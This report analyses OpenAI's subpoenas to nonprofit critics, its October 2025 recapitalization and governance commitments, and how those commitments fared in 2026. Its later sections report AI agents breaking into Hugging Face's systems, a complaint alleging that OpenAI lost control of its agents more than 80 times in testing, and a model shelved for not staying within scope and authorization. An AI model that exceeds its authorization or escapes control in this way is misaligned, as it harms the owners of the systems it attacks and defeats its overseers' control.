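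The subpoenas are also open to a constitutional objection, because American courts recognize that forcing a political group to reveal its supporters or internal discussions can scare people away from joining it. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger*, a case about California's ban on same-sex marriage, the Ninth Circuit protected a campaign's internal communications from the other side's document requests. thezvi cited that case in what he called an amateur legal analysis, and argued that several of OpenAI's requests were too broad to meet the standard. No judge appears to have ruled on this objection as it applies to Encode.

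### Kwon's defense

Kwon said Musk was suing OpenAI to damage it for his own financial benefit. Encode had been one of the first outside groups to file in Musk's support, and it had not fully disclosed its funders. Kwon found it odd for a safety organization to side with Musk, and said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He argued that a group that enters a lawsuit should expect a subpoena, which he said was routine and did not imply wrongdoing. He added that if Encode had no relevant documents, it could say so.

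Many replies pointed to the request about SB 53. In a second post, Kwon said that asking for "all" documents is standard language, which the lawyers then negotiate down. "Focusing on one word ignores the other hundreds", he wrote. He denied that OpenAI had opposed the bill and said that its employees were free to disagree with the company about regulation. He also said that OpenAI's outside law firm had used its usual vendor to deliver the legal papers, and that deputies often do such work part-time. He had heard that someone called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time, but Calvin's thread did not mention a call.

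The explanation about the deputy is plausible, and Kwon was right that lawyers often start with broad requests. The recipient can object, and the two sides usually negotiate. But a large company can afford this much more easily than a nonprofit with three employees, which has to pay a lawyer before negotiations start.

Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI, gave the most detailed reply. He had worked with several of the subpoenaed groups on the Not For Private Gain letter, so he was not neutral. Page pointed out that filing an amicus brief does not make a group a party to a case. He wrote that nonprofits file such briefs all the time and that it is "HIGHLY unusual" to subpoena them for it. Delaware's attorney general had filed one in the same case, and Page joked that her subpoena must be on its way.

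He also said that Encode's brief already contained information about its funding. Kwon may still have been right that the disclosure was incomplete, because a statement about who paid for a brief doesn't list all of an organization's donors. But Page argued that OpenAI had no general right to learn who funds its critics. He accepted that it could ask outsiders about Musk's alleged harassment, as long as it had good grounds and kept its requests narrow.

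Kwon's argument that Encode had entered the case also did not explain the other subpoenas. Page knew of three more recipients: the Midas Project, the campaign group Ekō, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST). None had filed an amicus brief in Musk's case, though all had campaigned against the restructuring. OpenAI had also asked LASST about two other California bills, SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and AB 501, which was originally written to block OpenAI's conversion.

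By mid-October at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* lists the San Francisco Foundation and FLI among them.

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which had helped compile the OpenAI Files, received one subpoena at his home in Oklahoma and another for the organization. Johnston wrote on X that if OpenAI had just asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish" and left it there. OpenAI instead asked for everything he had on its governance and investors. He said that complying would in practice have meant listing every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public he had talked to about the restructuring.

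Kwon replied that several organizations, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring, and that this raised questions about who funded them. He posted Johnston's subpoena and noted that it did not mention SB 53. The omission supports his claim that the bill was not the main target. But the subpoena also weakens his first defense, because OpenAI used it to demand a list of all funders from a group whose only link to the lawsuit was agreeing with Musk about the restructuring.

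### Reactions inside and outside OpenAI

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, responded on X that "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career" he had to say that this did not seem great. He took no position on SB 53 and agreed that Musk was out to get the company, but he warned that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He recalled the exit agreements that OpenAI had dropped in 2024, and said the lesson was never even to seem to target "the little guy".

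Helen Toner, the former director, praised the company's work on monitoring its models' written reasoning and publishing safety reports about them, but criticized "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work." Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who often disagrees with AI safety advocates, read the list Kwon had posted and concluded that it did not support Kwon's account.

The technology journalist Timothy Lee accused OpenAI of "scorched-earth legal tactics", a description that Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, called "extremely hyperbolic". Lee replied that in 20 years of covering such cases he had never heard of a company behaving this way. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch thought OpenAI had overreached but gave it credit for using the courts, where people can examine and challenge what it does.

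Lee later suggested a less sinister explanation, that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That would explain why the requests were so broad without implying a plan to punish supporters of SB 53. Kwon defended the subpoenas as routine rather than offering that explanation and apologizing. Calvin and others suspected Lehane, who has a reputation for hard-edged political campaigns. According to Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, one friend summed up Lehane's attitude to nonprofits with money from a rival billionaire as "I'm gonna fucking sue". Transformer also cautioned that his role in any particular tactic is often hard to know, and nobody has shown that he ordered the subpoenas.

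### Was Musk behind the critics?

OpenAI's best lead for connecting its critics to Musk was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which received $10 million from him in 2015 and has funded Encode. That connection was a reason to ask about Musk's role, but a ten-year-old gift to one of Encode's funders is very weak evidence of who directs Encode. Encode and the Midas Project both denied receiving any money from Musk. According to Page, all four of the subpoena recipients he discussed had publicly criticized Musk.

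It was also not strange for a safety organization to support Musk's motion. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, replied to Kwon that most people working on AI safety were skeptical of the restructuring. People who signed the spring 2025 petition and open letter had objected to it for reasons that did not depend on Musk. Encode's brief is what one would expect from a group that shared their concerns, so it is poor evidence of a hidden backer.

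OpenAI had better grounds for suspecting that Musk was coordinating with other billionaires. According to Fortune (2026), court filings from August 2025 showed that he had approached Zuckerberg about financing his bid for OpenAI, though neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed on. That approach explains why Meta appears in the requests to Encode, but it does not connect Encode to the bid.

In April 2026, the month the trial began, OpenAI asked the attorneys general to investigate Musk. After the verdict, OpenAI wrote that journalists had reported on a "smear campaign headed by Elon and his intermediaries" and that there was evidence of repeated coordination with Zuckerberg. It did not accuse Encode, the Midas Project or any other nonprofit of taking part in that summary. OpenAI has not publicly shown that Musk paid for or directed the groups it subpoenaed. The trial did not settle that question,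 because the jury considered only Musk's claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending, and more evidence could still emerge.

### The magistrate's order and the outcome

Calvin wrote that a magistrate judge had "chastised" OpenAI for its conduct in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side collects evidence. He may have meant a ruling from late August 2025 in a dispute over Musk's bid. OpenAI wanted documents from Meta and testimony from Musk and his fellow bidders. According to The Star's *Musk's lawyers try to stop OpenAI obtaining bid documents from Meta* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers argued that the testimony was more necessary because Musk's side had said they discussed the bid mostly out loud. Musk's lawyers replied that the requests were irrelevant to the current phase of the case.

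Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that the magistrate judge blocked further discovery by OpenAI on the bid and on any role Meta and Zuckerberg had played in it, finding that this discovery would have to wait. If Calvin had this order in mind, it does not show that a judge condemned the subpoenas to nonprofits. However, the order undercuts part of the subpoena to Encode, because OpenAI asked that small charity about the same bid in request 9.

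Encode formally objected and refused to hand over its private communications. Calvin told Goldman that OpenAI had "not said anything since". Kwon described civil exchanges between the lawyers, in which Calvin's side denied having some of the documents and refused to answer other requests. The two accounts are compatible if the exchanges came before the formal objection. But if OpenAI had meant its demand for "all" documents as an opening offer, it would naturally have proposed something narrower after the objection, and by Calvin's account it never did. OpenAI could also have asked a judge to enforce the subpoenas, but there is no sign that it tried. By October 10 the deadline for collecting evidence had passed. Kwon wrote, "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," though he complained that most of OpenAI's questions were still unanswered.

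## The October 2025 recapitalization and how its commitments have held up

The attorneys general finished negotiating with OpenAI in the last week of October 2025. Bonta's office agreed to the California memorandum on October 27. The next day Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and OpenAI completed the recapitalization. Its capped-profit subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation.

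### Who owned what

After the deal, the Foundation held about 26% of the PBC, worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft could have blocked the restructuring, and Obsolete reported that the company agreed to it in exchange for new partnership terms and a stake of about 27%, worth $135 billion. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47% or so, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

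The Foundation also got a warrant, which gives it the right to receive more shares if the PBC's shares rise at least tenfold in value within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers.

In return, the nonprofit gave up its claim on all profits above the cap. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. For example, if investors had put in a total of $10 billion, with returns capped at 100 times their investment, they could have collected at most $1 trillion.

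| Total profit paid out | Nonprofit's part under the old cap | Foundation's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | About $350 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

In this example, the nonprofit does better with shares as long as total profit stays below about $1.35 trillion, and far worse if OpenAI earns the enormous sums the cap was meant for. The figures leave out the warrant, the nonprofit's small stake in the old company, and any new shares that would shrink the Foundation's percentage. The real break-even point is hard to work out because OpenAI has not published the details of its investors' caps. Those investors had put in much more than $10 billion by 2025, which would raise the break-even point.

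### Control with a quarter of the shares

The Foundation controls the PBC through its Class N common stock. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), this stock gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the stock.

Other shareholders have less power over the board. They can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), and they cannot choose the replacements.

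The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval before it can:

- change its stated mission
- change its corporate governance guidelines
- sell the company or its main assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other shares that vote on directors, with an exception for some ordinary stock
- change its certificate of incorporation or bylaws in a way that particularly hurts the Class N holder

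The PBC's directors have the usual balancing duty on most questions, but on safety and security they may consider only the mission. This gave the coalition part of what it had asked for in May, which was for the mission to come first in every decision.

The Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the Foundation's board. It can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Its chair, the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the PBC, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

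The Foundation must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut in the rights of the Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to study the change, but he has no veto under the memorandum, so he would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court to stop it.

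### How a dispute over a release would play out

If OpenAI wanted to release a model that had passed its internal tests, but Kolter's committee thought the tests had missed something, the committee could demand more safeguards or block the release. If the matter reached the PBC's board, its directors would have to decide based on the mission alone, so lost revenue would not be a valid reason to overrule the committee.

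If the PBC released the model anyway, the Foundation could try to enforce the committee's approval right, which the two had agreed to put in a contract. It could also dismiss the PBC's directors, but that would be awkward because everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter was also a PBC director when the deal closed.

A dangerous model that the committee had approved would be harder to stop. Either attorney general could argue in court that the Foundation's directors had violated their duty to the mission. But a model release does not trigger the 21-day notice, and senior PBC staff only have to be available to meet Bonta's office quarterly, or more often as needed. The state might not hear of the problem until the model was in use.

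Disputes about the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum contains no penalty for breaking a commitment, so the attorney general would have to ask a judge for a remedy. He also reserved all his other legal rights, including his power to supervise charities.

### The case for the deal

According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Jennings sought in her review to put safety before the PBC's financial interests, keep the nonprofit in control, and secure it fair treatment in both money and access to OpenAI's technology. Her office hired outside lawyers and an independent financial adviser, Moelis & Company. In the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta likewise said he had won concessions to ensure that "charitable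 assets are used for their intended purpose".

Taylor called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today." He also argued that the Foundation now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". The Foundation announced that it would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and protecting society against risks from AI. The point about resources is OpenAI's best argument about the money, because shares have value now, while a claim on profits above a very high cap pays nothing for years and may never pay.

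### The case against it

In its November 2025 statement, Not For Private Gain called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but "still inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission". The signers regretted that the rule about safety decisions did not explicitly cover other areas where profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying. OpenAI's earlier promise that the nonprofit would govern AGI was gone, as was the exclusion of AGI technology from Microsoft's license. The signers also worried that the warrant gives the Foundation a financial reason to favor speed when the public might need caution.

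The PBC adopted OpenAI's Charter, including the promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival. A lawyer in Jennings's office called this "one of the key concessions that we got". But OpenAI did not write the promise into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so the coalition concluded that it does not legally bind the company.

Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who signed that statement, told Obsolete that the safety rule and the committee's power to halt releases were "silver linings". He thought the power to hire and fire directors was worth much less because the two boards were almost identical. Todor Markov, another former employee, thought the outcome was better than he had expected. He pointed out that people on both boards still owe a duty to the mission as Foundation directors, and that the attorneys general can enforce that duty.

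Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history, objecting mainly to how little the nonprofit received. He argued that its control of the company should alone have entitled it to between 20% and 40% of the PBC. On that view, the 26% stake might have compensated the nonprofit only for control, with little or nothing left for its claim on profits above the cap.

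His argument about control is weakened by the fact that the nonprofit kept some control and should not also be paid in full for it. His point about the cap is stronger. Obsolete cited an estimate by the economist Anton Korinek that could put OpenAI's value at $30.9 trillion if it built AGI. At that value, Microsoft would have collected less than 1% under the old rules, and most of the rest would have gone to the nonprofit.

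Neither state published a valuation with its announcement. In the memorandum, Bonta based his decision not to object partly on OpenAI's own assurance that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. Moelis advised Jennings, but without its figures outsiders cannot tell how it valued the unlikely outcomes in which the nonprofit would have received trillions under the old cap.

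People also argued over whether OpenAI had pressured California. On October 28 Altman wrote on X that he had told Bonta two weeks earlier that OpenAI would not "threaten to leave if sued". Obsolete contrasted this with executives' earlier statements to the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave the state if it could not restructure. Bonta took the possibility of a move seriously enough to make keeping both headquarters in California the first commitment in the memorandum.

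### The boards and the money in 2026

The coalition checked OpenAI's record against 20 commitments in September 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) rated five as met and another eight as presumably met, since nothing public suggested otherwise. It judged three potentially broken: the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the promise to give the Foundation the staff and resources it needs, and the requirement that most PBC directors be independent. The other four were partly met, unclear or not yet due. The signers were hardly neutral, since they included Nathan Calvin of Encode and Tyler Whitmer of LASST, whose groups were among those OpenAI had subpoenaed, but they did credit the company where they found evidence for it.

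The overlap between the boards has barely changed. OpenAI had a year to find a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 it added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer, which the coalition saw as a possible conflict of interest. The PBC's board decides for itself whether such a relationship compromises a director's judgment.

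On September 9, about six weeks before the deadline, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board but not the company's. That left nine of the Foundation's 11 directors on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website where critics grade the company's first year under the deal, dismissed the appointment as an apparent public relations move. The same critics had complained to Bonta in May about the overlapping boards. The timing may well have been convenient, but Christiano has the kind of expertise the coalition wanted in November 2025, when it asked for a new director who could help the Foundation oversee safety decisions.

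By September 2026 the Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion. In March it made its first full-time hires and said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year. That is less than 1% of the stake, while the law would require a private foundation to pay out about 5%. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, which may explain some of the delay. In September the Foundation still had no chief executive, and the PBC had not yet published its first annual report on its progress toward the mission.

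OpenAI's critics also accuse it of removing safety from its mission. The nonprofit's annual tax return used to describe the mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", but the description no longer includes the word "safely". The memorandum protects the mission as stated in the certificate of incorporation, and the coalition found no public change to that mission since the recapitalization. The Charter, which has a section on long-term safety, was also still on OpenAI's website. The new tax wording therefore does not breach the memorandum.

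### The Safety and Security Committee's record

The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from the Musk trial. Kolter testified in May 2026 that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that the committee's requests for more data had caused other delays. He said he had met no pushback. The testimony was sworn, but it came from the committee's own chair, and the public does not know why the committee intervened.

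The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that they have their own staff to help oversee the PBC. When lawyers at the trial asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had employees working on AI safety research, he said that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". The Foundation does not need to run its own laboratory, but Kolter's committee has to judge the PBC's safety work, and it will struggle to do that if it depends on the PBC for all its information.

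OpenAI's safety rules have also fallen behind its models. The Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, left the safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities to a later version, which OpenAI planned to write before it built such a model. That version was not ready in August 2026, when OpenAI made a preliminary finding that a forthcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI promised to update the framework, add safeguards and slow its training in the meantime. The committee can demand safeguards without a written rule, but it would have had little to judge OpenAI's choices against.

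In late September OpenAI shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). This was the kind of commercially costly decision in favor of safety that the attorneys general had wanted to make possible. It is unclear whether the committee was involved. If the PBC's managers made the decision themselves, it reflects well on them but is not evidence that the Foundation's oversight works.

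### California's lawsuit and Delaware's subpoena

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI said the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation, but it has not said publicly whether the committee knew of earlier warning signs.

Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Bonta's office opened its own investigation in September and issued a subpoena around the start of October. On November 16, Bonta sued both the Foundation and the PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on the state's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful and deceptive business practices, and its public nuisance law, which lets the state ask a court to end a danger to the public.

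Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards, while assuring the public that its safeguards were adequate. He calls the breach "entirely foreseeable". According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices, impose civil penalties and make it give up profits from the conduct. He still has to prove these allegations.

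The first page of the complaint does not cite charity law, and Bonta does not mention the memorandum in his opening account of the case. He may have chosen the easier route. The unfair competition law provides for civil penalties, which the memorandum does not, and he can argue that OpenAI misled the public without first settling what counts as a safety decision or what its directors were thinking.

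The suit is still relevant to the memorandum because OpenAI had promised to give Bonta's office "timely information about its operations", and he now accuses it of stonewalling. He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with published material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, the regular meetings OpenAI agreed to in 2025 have not given the state the information it needs.

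OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the breach, strengthened its safeguards and engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office (quoted in Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His first point is fair, since other labs have had similar incidents, but it is a weaker defense for OpenAI than for most of them because OpenAI's directors accepted a duty to put the mission first on safety in exchange for permission to restructure.

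Delaware has not gone as far. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on November 2 that Jennings's office had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena after the breach. When the deal closed, Jennings had warned that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". The subpoena lets her gather evidence before she decides whether to go to court.
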